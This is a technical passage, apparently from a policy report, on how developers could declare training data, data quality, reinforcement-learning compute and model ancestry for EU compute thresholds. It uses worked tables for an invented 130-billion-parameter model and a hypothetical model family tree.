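On the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, developers report the number of data points and their unit, such as tokens, images, or hours of video, but the form has no separate fields for unique tokens or passes over the data. The table below adds these fields, with entries for the invented 130-billion-parameter model from the discussion of which compute to count.

| Field | Entry for the invented model |
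|---|---|
| Text tokens processed | 10 trillion |
| Unique text tokens | 7.7 trillion |
| Removal of duplicates | Exact copies and documents with similar wording |
| Unique tokens and passes by source | English web: 5 trillion, 1 pass; other web: 1 trillion, 1 pass; code: 0.5 trillion, 4 passes; books: 0.2 trillion, 5 passes; synthetic: 1 trillion, 1 pass |
| Rephrased text | 0.6 trillion of the synthetic tokens, from 0.1 trillion tokens of web text |
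| Bytes of unique text | 30.7 trillion |
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary of 128,000; 4.2 bytes per token for English, 3.0 for other languages, 3.3 for code |
| Regularisation | Weight decay of 0.1 |
| Images, audio and video | None |

For a model trained on other media, the last line would give the number of images or hours, the resolution, the frames or slices per second, and the tokens for each.

Passes by source matter because very different datasets can have the same total and unique token counts. The effective-data formula, applied to each source separately, makes this model's 10 trillion tokens equivalent to about 9.8 trillion unique tokens. A dataset with 7.68 trillion tokens seen once and 20 billion seen 116 times would have the same counts, 10 trillion processed and 7.7 trillion unique, but would be equivalent to only 8.0 trillion. The predicted loss differs by only 0.003 between the two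 datasets, although the formula leaves out any harm from overfitting to the repeated tokens.

Repetition in mixed datasets like these is less well understood than full repetition. Chai and Xiong found that repeating only part of the data did about a quarter of the harm that their formula for full repetition implied. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) develops a formula for the case where one source is plentiful and the others are scarce. A reader needs the figures for each source to use either result.

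## Describing data quality and mixture

Two training runs can have the same parameter count, token count and compute and still produce models of very different ability, because their training data differ. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained two models with 6.9 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens each, using about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP per model. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, scored 37.3% on MMLU. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline, a web dataset that the team filtered, scored 50.8%. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss, 2.14, for both models.

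Models trained with the same compute can differ in capability because of their data. Better data lowers the compute needed for a given result, and a different mixture changes which abilities a model has at a given loss.

### Better data as a compute multiplier

DataComp-LM is a testbed in which only the data varies. Researchers choose text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, train a model on it with fixed settings, and test the model on 53 tasks. CORE, a combined score for 22 of these tasks, is 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

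Filtering made the biggest difference in the team's own experiments. Their best filter was a simple classifier trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were good text, taken from a set of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a forum for simple explanations. The other half were random web pages. The classifier scored every document in the pool, and the team kept the top 10%.

A compute multiplier expresses the gain from better data as the factor by which compute would have to rise to get the same result from the original data. The table shows four runs with 6.9 billion parameters.

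| Dataset | Tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 138 billion | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 276 billion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 138 billion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 276 billion | 48.9 | 50.8 |

The model trained on 138 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline beat the one trained on twice as much FineWeb-Edu, so the multiplier is at least 2. If each doubling of FineWeb-Edu added as many points as the first, matching the shorter DCLM-Baseline run's score would take about 3.2 times the compute for CORE and 2.1 times for MMLU.

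Li and colleagues also report a much larger factor. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline, came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. The comparison is not controlled, because the models also differ in design and training method. In addition, most of Llama's extra compute went into training on tokens far beyond the compute-optimal number. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that Llama's loss would be only about 0.04 lower if the two models used identical data, so a modest improvement in data could make up for a large difference in compute.

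It is unclear how far a multiplier measured on small models applies to large ones. A reader could treat data with a multiplier of 2 as twice as many tokens. In the corrected formula, that lowers the loss by 0.039 for a run with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, but by only 0.008 for the invented model with 130 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Better data may help large models more than this suggests. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to include the mixture, h, in a scaling law:

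L = E(h) + A/N^α + B/D^β

L = E(h) + A(h)/N^α + B(h)/D^β

In the first formula, the mixture changes only the fixed part of the loss, so a better mixture lowers the loss by the same amount at every scale. In the second, the mixture also changes how much loss comes from limited parameters and data. The improvement can then grow or shrink with scale, and a mixture that is better for a small model can be worse for a large one.

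### How the mixture changes what a loss is worth

Some abilities hardly develop without suitable data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes models trained on C4, a dataset of general web text, with between 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The models scored at chance on code and mathematics, but beat chance by more than 10 points on eight other benchmarks.

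To measure less extreme effects, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared each model's loss on one set of text with its loss on another. The two are related by a formula from *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024):

L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x could be the loss on general web text and L_y the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark. E_x and E_y are the lowest values of these losses a model can reach with its training data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Further training moves a model along this curve.

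Mayilvahanan and colleagues used over 6,000 checkpoints to test what shifts the curve. They changed one factor at a time, mostly in models with about 420 million parameters. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different design, generally had only a small effect. Model size, context length and training settings had almost no effect. Because the curve depends on the data, a loss predicts ability only within one data mixture.

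A developer who has a scaling law for one dataset can also use the formula to estimate, from only a few runs on a second dataset, how models trained on the second would scale.

### Training on material close to the test

A small amount of data that resembles the test can raise a benchmark score considerably. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" for practices such as adding questions and answers to the pre-training data, or choosing the data mixture by its benchmark results. They consider these practices legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

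One study compared 56 base models (pre-trained only) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The study then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the newer models led by only 0.5 points on each test, which was not statistically significant.

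For a model pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, this preparation for MMLU would add less than 0.005% to the training compute, too little to show in a headline figure.

Two further experiments support the explanation:

- **Recreating the gap:** When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models, these beat their original versions by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Giving both groups the same further preparation removed the difference.
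- **Changing the format:** On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, older and newer models did about equally well when the evaluators compared how likely each model found the possible answers. When the models had to choose from a printed list of options, as in MMLU, the newer ones led by 12 and 11 points.

The second result suggests that the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests and had not simply memorised the questions. Similarly, when Li and colleagues removed text from DCLM-Baseline that overlapped with MMLU questions, the model's score did not fall.

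Preparation also changes how much compute a model needs to score above chance. Older models needed about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to do so on MMLU. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they needed 5.6 × 10^20, or 23 times less.

Benchmarks also agree more on how they rank models when every model has had the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Fine-tuning every model for each benchmark raised the average agreement between rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. A base model's loss before this fine-tuning also predicted its scores afterwards, which suggests that loss is a better guide to what a model could do with preparation than to its raw scores.

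Some differences between models remain after all of them have been prepared for the same benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that developers had fine-tuned for mathematics, which scored 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then trained all the models on the benchmark questions, using one question with its answer and otherwise rewarding whichever answer a model gave most often. The average gap almost disappeared, but a version trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead.

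The benefit of newer training methods also depends on the subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the scores of thousands of post-trained models to estimate the best results that developers typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, these results changed little between successive periods up to March 2025, but in mathematics they kept improving.

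The score unadjusted for preparation is more relevant to people who will use the model as released, while the score after equal preparation better indicates what someone could achieve by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning may also teach some of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, so a gap that disappears after equal preparation doesn't prove that the original difference was only a matter of format.

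### What to declare when quality has no unit

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, argue that regulators should consider the size and content of training data as well as compute. Size can be declared in tokens or bytes, but quality has no agreed unit. Li and colleagues found that human ratings had limited value for identifying good training data. Counting better text as more effective tokens doesn't fully work either, according to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. A declarer therefore has to report several indirect measures of quality.

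**Shares by domain and language** can reveal likely gaps, such as weak programming in a model trained on almost no code. They indicate little about quality within each domain. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with Wikipedia, books, code and other sources that developers usually consider good. This raised the CORE score by 2.2 points when the web text was C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the web text was DCLM-Baseline. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) also cites research on domains that help or interfere with each other, so a reader can't simply add up the domains' separate effects. Overall shares also omit the order of the data. For example, Li and colleagues raised the share of mathematics to 30% near the end of their largest run.

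**The share of synthetic data** shows how much of the text came from other models, but the effect of that text depends on how the developer made it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, rewritten web pages helped much less than one would expect from their token count. By contrast, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept an advantage in mathematics even after equal preparation. Developers therefore need to report the generating model's name and the type of text it produced along with the share.

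**The filtering rate** is the share of the original text that the developer kept. In DataComp-LM, the rate affected CORE scores less than the choice of examples of good text used to train the filter. Keeping 10%, 15% or 20% with the best filter gave scores of 41.0, 39.8 and 38.7, while keeping 10% with a classifier trained on different examples gave scores as low as 34.7. The rate also depends on the starting dataset, since a developer who begins with already filtered text will discard less of it.

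**The cut-off date**, the date of the newest training data, shows which published benchmarks the data could contain. It is only a rough guide to how much test-like material to expect, because developers differ in their practices and can train a new model on old data. A direct statement about exam-style data, and about whether benchmark results influenced the mixture, would be more useful.

**Results from a small standard model** measure the effect of the data directly. The declarer trains a model of a fixed design on a sample of the data and compares it with the same model trained on a public dataset. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small models predict larger ones by training 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the compute of the largest, identified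 which of two datasets was better for the largest models in about 80% of pairs. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests whether models with 4 to 90 million parameters can rank the same datasets.

The standard-model test has several weaknesses:

- **Scale:** An 80% success rate at 1 billion parameters says little about models a hundred times larger, especially as Magnusson and colleagues often saw one dataset overtake another as models grew.
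- **Difficult abilities:** Small models fail most programming tasks, but the probability they give to correct answers still predicted the ranking of datasets in about 80% of pairs. On two mathematics benchmarks, this did not help.
- **Training settings:** *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. An accurate scaling law appeared only after a search of 256 combinations, so a single standard setting could favour one dataset over another.
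- **Sampling:** A small sample doesn't reproduce the effects of repeated text or of a change in the mixture late in training.

The table shows how a developer could report these measures for the invented 130-billion-parameter model.

| Field | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Shares of tokens processed | English web 50%, web in other languages 10%, code 20%, books 10%, synthetic 10% |
| Changes during training | Half of the last 0.5 trillion tokens are code |
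| Synthetic text | 1 trillion tokens from the developer's own 200-billion-parameter model, 0.6 trillion of them rephrased web text |
| Filtering | Kept 6 trillion of 50 trillion tokens of raw web text; the classifier's examples of good text were textbook pages |
| Test-like material | 20 billion synthetic tokens of exam-style questions; benchmark results influenced the mixture |
| Cut-off date | January 2026 |
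| Standard model | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens, three runs; on average 3 points better than with DCLM-Baseline |

The 3-point advantage in the last line could be partly due to random variation between runs. Magnusson and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same data can vary with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. At 2 points, with three runs on each dataset, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points. More runs would reduce this error, and each would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute for the final pre-training run.

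## Reporting reinforcement learning and other post-training separately

A model's parameters, tokens and data mixture support a prediction of its abilities at the end of pre-training, but developers usually change the weights further after that. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from judgements about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts tasks with checkable results and learns from its successes and failures.

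Supervised fine-tuning follows the 6ND rule. Reinforcement learning needs a different count, because the model has to generate its own training data.

### How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens of them, before it gives an answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained such models on mathematics problems. Each round of training has four steps:

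1. The developer selects a batch of prompts, such as 48 problems.
2. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, for example 16. Each answer is a rollout. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
3. A program checks each final answer and scores the rollout 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The computer compares each score with the group's average. It then changes the weights so that the tokens in above-average rollouts become more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely.

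If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Khatri and colleagues leave such groups out of the update, and stop using a problem once the model solves it on at least 90% of attempts.

Many tasks have no answer that a simple program can check. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work. Other language models judged its research reports, for instance by splitting each report into separate claims and checking whether the cited documents supported them.

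### Counting generation and updates

Generating a token takes only a forward pass, while learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, therefore count:

C = 2N × D_gen + 6N × D_upd

D_gen is the number of tokens in the rollouts, including the prompts, and D_upd is the number of tokens in the updates. A rollout used for two updates counts twice in D_upd.

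Some methods also run a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, to keep the new version from drifting too far from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds 2N per token for this. If every generated token goes through all three steps, the total is 10N per token, or 8N without a reference model.

In that case the updates take three times as much computation as generation. Generation takes more when less than a third of the tokens go into updates. Suppose the developer of the invented 130-billion-parameter model generates 160 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, in groups of 16, and runs no reference model. Only 19% of the groups contain both right and wrong answers. This is the share to expect if the model solves each problem on 1.3% of attempts, or on 98.7%. The developer uses only these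 groups, which contain about 0.3 trillion of the 1.6 trillion tokens:

Generation: 2 × (130 × 10^9) × (1.6 × 10^12) ≈ 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Updates: 6 × (130 × 10^9) × (0.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Generation accounts for 64% of the total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and an estimate based only on the number of update tokens would omit it. A reader who knew only the number of generated tokens and applied the 8N rule would get 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than two and a half times the actual total.

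The Go program AlphaGo Zero is a more extreme case. Its search took about 540 times as much computation as training on the result. An update takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so each search was equivalent to about 1,600 forward passes. Language models can come close to the 540-to-1 ratio on hard problems. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the developer trains only on the successes, generating the attempts takes about 333 times as much computation as the updates.

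Scoring also adds to the total. A program that compares two numbers uses almost no computation, but a reward model with M parameters uses about 2M FLOP for every token it reads or writes. A 30-billion-parameter reward model that read all the rollouts in the example once would add 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 15%. Judges that reason at length or check each claim separately use more computation. Chen and colleagues used 32 extra chips for their judges and counted them separately, so a reader can include or exclude them depending on the relevant rules.

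Training stages can also overlap. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes runs that mix ordinary training text into the reinforcement learning updates. For such a run, the developer can declare the text tokens and rollout tokens in the updates separately, because the model learns different things from them even though each token takes 6N FLOP.

### Why generation uses chips less efficiently

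During an update, the computer already has the whole rollout and can process all its tokens at once. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the computer has to produce them one at a time and read the model's weights from memory again for each one.

An H800 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only about 3.35 trillion bytes, so it has to do about 295 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. Each rollout needs one multiplication and one addition per two-byte weight, so the chip does one operation per byte for each rollout in progress. With 30 rollouts at a time, it can reach at most about 10% of its peak. Larger batches help, but each rollout needs its own stored attention values, which take up memory and reading time. Rollouts also vary in length, so chips may have to wait for the longest ones. Khatri and colleagues reduced this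 waiting by having some chips generate continuously while others updated the weights.

Chen and colleagues report a utilisation of 85% for continued pre-training, and 35% and 56% for two stages of reinforcement learning. The 85% figure is far above the usual range of 20–60% for large training runs, so their measure may differ from model FLOP utilisation. The differences between stages are still a good reason to report utilisation separately for each.

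The difference matters when a reader estimates compute from chip-hours. If the invented model's developer used H800s at 15% utilisation for generation and 40% for updates, generation would take about 780,000 chip-hours and updates about 164,000. A reader who assumed 40% utilisation for all of these chip-hours would get 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the true total.

### Why the total cannot be added to pre-training

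A model learns from every token of text in pre-training, whereas a reinforcement learning rollout of 10,000 tokens may yield a single score, and many rollouts yield nothing useful. As with selected synthetic data, the compute used for reinforcement learning depends on how many attempts the developer discards.

The loss formula has no term for this computation. If a reader counted the invented model's 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP as extra pre-training, the predicted loss would fall by only about 0.001. At the earlier rate of 3 MMLU points per 0.01 of loss, that is a gain of about 0.3 points.

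Reinforcement learning has greatly improved some benchmark scores. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models from 2024 and reports that GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while the reasoning model o1 scored 77% at its high setting. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

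These figures are only suggestive. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and Epoch AI had to guess the amount of compute. Part of the gain came from the extra compute o1 used when answering. But even if the reasoning training took several times more compute than Epoch AI supposes, the pre-training formula would not have predicted gains of this size.

### How results grow with reinforcement learning compute

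Reinforcement learning has scaling laws of its own. Khatri and colleagues describe its results with a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If B is 2, the model makes 10% of the gain by a third of C_mid, 50% by C_mid, 90% by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore produce most of the improvement or almost none, depending on where on the curve the increase begins.

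Khatri and colleagues' longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 chip-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. However, the performance ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while identical runs differed by only about 0.02. Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. They measured compute in chip-hours, so a reader with a FLOP total could not use their constants directly.

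They fitted these curves to results on problems from the same collection as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of abilities. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The predictions were reliable in mathematics but much less so in programming and planning. A straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the early results about as well as the levelling curve. Later, the line did better for the run trained only on mathematics, while the levelling curve did better for the run that also included programming. Early results may therefore not show how close a model is to its ceiling.

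The base model matters at least as much as the method. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

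Shen and colleagues measured this dependence with chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They pre-trained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Over the range they tested, they describe the results with:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pre-training tokens, C_RL is the reinforcement learning compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. Models with lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest C_ref and 0.99 at the largest. Models with more pre-training tokens also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, at 14 points between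 10 and 200 billion pre-training tokens.

This formula is close to what the reader of a declaration needs, because it combines the pre-training loss with a separate figure for reinforcement learning. But f and g come from small models and one kind of task, and the straight line stops fitting the data as scores approach their maximum. A reader would need to refit the formula for a large general-purpose model.

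The training method also affects how much a model gains per FLOP. Setlur and colleagues used 1,000 problems that their starting Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning made slow progress because most groups of attempts contained no right answer. They then sampled many more attempts to collect one correct solution to each problem, and let the model start some of its training attempts partway through that solution. This method reached the same training score as the best alternative with half the compute, including the compute used to collect the solutions.

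### Reinforcement learning's share of total compute

According to Epoch AI, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3, is one of the few later models with a public figure for reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of 100,000 H800 chip-hours and put this at 3.75% of pre-training compute, which matches the ratio of reinforcement learning chip-hours to pre-training chip-hours. Epoch AI puts the share at one-fifth.

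The chip-hours settle most of this disagreement. Epoch AI's figure, one-fifth of DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. 100,000 H800-hours provide at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 16 bits, or 7.1 × 10^23 at 8 bits, so that figure would require at least 93% utilisation. At a more plausible 10–30% of the 16-bit peak, the run used between 3.6 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1–3% of pre-training compute. Even so, Epoch AI reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%.

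The share has probably grown a lot since then. Khatri and colleagues cite company statements that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. These multiples alone don't determine the share. If pre-training compute stayed the same, a tenfold rise from Grok 3 would bring reinforcement learning to 20% of pre-training compute if it started at 2%, and to 100% if it started at 10%.

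Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At those rates, reinforcement learning would go from 2% of pre-training compute to 100% in six months to a year. Growth that fast cannot last long, but it makes the reinforcement learning share of an older model a poor guide to the share in a new one.

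Most public compute figures for 2026 are totals that don't separate the stages of training. For example, Anthropic's chief science officer said in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. The chess experiments give only a rough idea of the split developers might aim for. Using a fitted formula, Shen and colleagues calculated that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of total compute for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

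### Why a score needs an answer budget

Reasoning models usually do better when they can use more tokens. Lambert reproduces two charts that OpenAI published in 2024, in which o1's accuracy on AIME rose with training compute and with the compute it used to answer. The invented model uses about 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP for a 10,000-token answer and 100 times as much for a million-token answer, not counting the extra attention computation in long texts. The training total is the same in both cases.

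Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that it is no longer safe to assume a model stops improving at the length of the longest answers it produced in training. Some recent models keep improving with far more compute per task than they used during training. For these models, a score measured at that length understates what a user with more compute could achieve.

Whether reinforcement learning improves a model's score can depend on how many attempts the model gets. On BoxNet, a planning task, training Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model on mathematics raised its success rate on single attempts from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On many mathematics tests, by contrast, training raised the score for one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved in 1,024. A declaration should therefore state, for each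 score, how many attempts the model had and how the evaluator chose among them.

Tools such as web search and a programming environment can also raise scores without extra training. The most informative declaration gives scores at several inference budgets, with and without tools. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### The fields for post-training

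The table below gives the entries for the invented model. The supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning entries add up to the 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP listed for them in the earlier ledger.

| Field | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64 billion tokens; 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Safety training | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Rollouts | 160 million, in groups of 16; 1.6 trillion tokens |
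| Update tokens | 0.3 trillion, all from rollouts |
| Reinforcement learning compute | Generation 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP; updates 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP; no reference model |
| Utilisation, 16-bit peak | 15% for generation, 40% for updates |
| Tasks | 250,000 problems with known answers: 70% mathematics, 30% science |
| Reward | Right or wrong, as judged by a 30-billion-parameter reward model; 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP to run |
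| Progress during training | Scores on held-out problems at ten points, with the compute used up to each |
| Answer budget for declared scores | 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens; one attempt; no tools |

The scores at ten points let a reader fit a curve and judge whether the model was still improving when training stopped. The kinds of task show where the curve is likely to apply. Even a small change in the mix of tasks can matter. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to 48,000 mathematics problems, the share of programming contest problems that the model could solve given many attempts moved in the opposite direction.

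## Declaring a model's ancestry: continued training, distillation and merging

Post-training always starts from existing weights, and so do many runs that developers call pre-training. A developer may continue training an older model, shrink it, combine it with another, or train a new model to imitate it. The compute of the last run is then a poor guide to the resulting model's capability. Suppose a developer removes half the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model that took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, then trains the remaining 50 billion on another 100 billion tokens. The last run uses 3 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/260 of the compute used in the original training.

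A declaration therefore has to cover the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models whose weights or outputs went into it. There are several ways to add up the compute behind those models, and for one model in the example below, the totals differ by a factor of almost 50.

### How one model descends from another

In continued pre-training, the developer trains an existing model on more text, often on a new subject or in a new language. The 6ND rule applies to each stage, and the model's total training compute is the sum over all stages.

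Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least, sometimes whole layers. The developer then retrains the smaller model to recover some of the lost ability. Applying the 6ND rule to the final parameter count and the total token count would understate the compute, because the model was larger for most of its training. In the example above, this would halve the estimate.

To convert a dense model to a mixture of experts, the developer copies each feed-forward block several times to make the experts, adds a router and continues training. With eight experts, a declarer who counted the dense model's training compute once per copy would report eight times what the developer used to train that model.

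Developers can also average the weights of several checkpoints saved during a run, and the average may do better on new text than the last checkpoint alone. Erben and colleagues treat this as ordinary training, because each checkpoint builds on the one before and the averaging takes almost no computation. If the checkpoints come from 8, 9 and 10 trillion tokens, the run counts as 10 trillion tokens, not 27 trillion. Merging combines the weights of models trained separately, usually from a shared base but on different data.

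In distillation, a new model, the student, learns from the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studies the version in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word. In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only that "cold" came next after "The weather today is". A teacher might give "cold" a probability of 30%, "warm" 25% and "nice" 20%, and the student learns to match the whole list. In another common version, the teacher generates text, which is synthetic data, and the student trains on it.

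### Which ancestors the rules count

The European Commission counts all the compute used to train inherited weights, whether the developer started from one model or merged several. Erben and colleagues reach the same result for merging by counting a shared base once and adding the compute of each branch.

Erben and colleagues make an exception for a mixture of experts built from existing models, counting only the compute of the largest one. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26, because joining them mostly brings together abilities they already had. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they know of no evidence that developers do.

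The main disagreement is about the compute used for teacher models. The European Commission leaves out the compute used to train them. It doesn't mention the compute used to run them, but its general rule of counting everything that contributed to the model's abilities suggests including it. Erben and colleagues also count only the compute used to run the teacher, as long as the teacher doesn't change during the student's training.

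Casper and colleagues would also count the compute used to train a developer's own teacher model. They interpret the Commission's 2025 draft guidelines as including this compute, but the final guidelines exclude it.

Their exemption for open resources also covers open base models, partly because records of how such models were made are often inconsistent. The exemption may suit a legal threshold, but it is unhelpful for predicting capability, because a model that continues training from an open base inherits the base's abilities regardless of who trained the base.

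### A family tree with several totals

Suppose a developer trains a base model and then continues training two copies of it, one on code and one on text in other languages. The developer averages the weights of the two copies to make a merged model, then trains a smaller model from random weights on the merged model's output probabilities.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens in this stage | Compute in this stage (10^24 FLOP) |
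|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 billion | 13 trillion | 7.8 |
| Code branch | 100 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.5 |
| Language branch | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 |
| Merged model | 100 billion | None | Almost 0 |
| Student | 10 billion | 4 trillion | 0.24 for training, 0.80 for running the teacher |

Running the teacher takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. In general, the ratio is N_T/(3 × N_S), where N_T and N_S are the teacher's and student's parameter counts, because the teacher needs only a forward pass for each token.

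The next table adds up the compute in different ways.

| Way of counting | Merged model (10^24 FLOP) | Student (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Last run only | Almost 0 | 0.24 |
| Full totals of both branches, plus later stages | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| European Commission | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Erben and colleagues | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Casper and colleagues | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Casper and colleagues, if the base were another developer's open model | 2.7 | 3.7 |

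The 18.3 figure is wrong because it counts the base model's compute twice, once through each branch. The European Commission has no explicit rule for shared ancestors, but the developer trained the base only once, so 10.5 is the natural reading.

The merged model is above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although neither branch is. If the developer had instead used the two branches as experts in a mixture of experts, the rule of Erben and colleagues would count only the 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the code branch and its base, plus any later training. So two models with the same ancestors could fall on different sides of the threshold depending on how the developer combined those ancestors.

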